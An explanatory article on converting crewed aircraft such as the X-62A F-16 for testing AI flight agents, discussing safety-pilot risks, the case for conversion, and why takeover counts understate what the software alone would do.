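Finally, a safety pilot makes the tests safer for the aircraft but is exposed to the software's mistakes. First Lieutenant James Wang, who flew in the missile tests, called one flight "extremely nauseating". Another time, he expected a left turn, but the agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Pilots about to turn hard tense their legs and stomach to keep blood in the brain. Software that turns hard without warning could make the safety pilot pass out, so the same mistake could endanger the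 aircraft and leave the pilot unable to take over. Testers can limit how quickly the software may increase the g-load, or have it warn the pilot before each hard turn.

### The case for conversion

Despite these hazards, conversion has advantages over building a new uncrewed aircraft. Engineers already know how an F-16 or a Caravan flies, how its parts fail and how to repair it. If a converted F-16 behaves strangely, they can suspect the new equipment first. By contrast, both the airframe and the software were new when the YFQ-42A crashed. Existing fleets also already have mechanics, spare parts and hangars. An authority that has certified a Caravan does not need to examine its wings again unless the conversion changes the load they carry.

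The strongest argument for conversion, though, is that a pilot can ride along during tests. The pilot takes off and lands, so engineers can study a new agent in mid-flight before it has learned to do either. If one agent fails, the crew can load another and carry on, which is how Have Remy fitted more than 100 test points into about six flights. Gray said that every AI test on the X-62A was "low risk", meaning no riskier than a normal F-16 flight. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat in May 2024. His ride is evidence that the Air Force trusted the whole arrangement, including the safety pilot, but it does not measure the software itself.

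The cost of conversion depends on the aircraft. In a 2025 paper, the test pilot argued that the one-of-a-kind X-62A takes too much money and time to support plans for more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft. VENOM partly addresses this by using standard F-16s, which lets DARPA fit the same kit to several jets. But an old fighter's engine, cockpit and airframe are still expensive to keep flying, so conversion may be more useful for developing software than for building a combat fleet.

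### Why a safety pilot's record does not carry over

Suppose a converted aircraft flies for 1,000 hours without a crash and its safety pilot takes over ten times. That record measures the safety of the software and the pilot together. If six of the ten situations would have ended in a crash, the software alone would have crashed about once every 170 hours. Estimating how many takeovers prevented a crash requires reconstructing each one, and a simulator may leave out whatever the pilot reacted to.

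A test record with no takeovers by the safety pilot is better than one with them, but it covers only the tasks the software performed. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, a person would fly the jet to and from the test area. The software would fly only by day, in clear weather and at safe heights. If another aircraft came near, the safety pilot would take control until that aircraft had left. Even a flawless flight would not show whether the software could land at night or avoid traffic, and it must do both when no one is aboard.

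Safety pilots also do work that takeover counts omit. They talk to controllers, watch the fuel, cancel a run when clouds move in and decide which agent to try next. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, all the X-62A's test flights carry a safety pilot, partly so that someone can take manual control if necessary. The jet's automatic safety trips also depend on the pilot, because each one leaves the aircraft flying steadily and hands control to a person, who then has to fly it home.

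A team that wants to fly with an empty cockpit can first list everything its safety pilots do and assign each task to software, equipment or people on the ground. It can then fly with a pilot told to do those tasks only when safety requires it, and count each time the pilot steps in. After that, it still has to fly with nobody aboard, over land where a crash would hurt no one. The Black Hawk's half-hour flight with nobody aboard in 2022 provides direct evidence of this kind, but by the 3/T rule, half an hour without a failure rules out only failure rates above six per hour.
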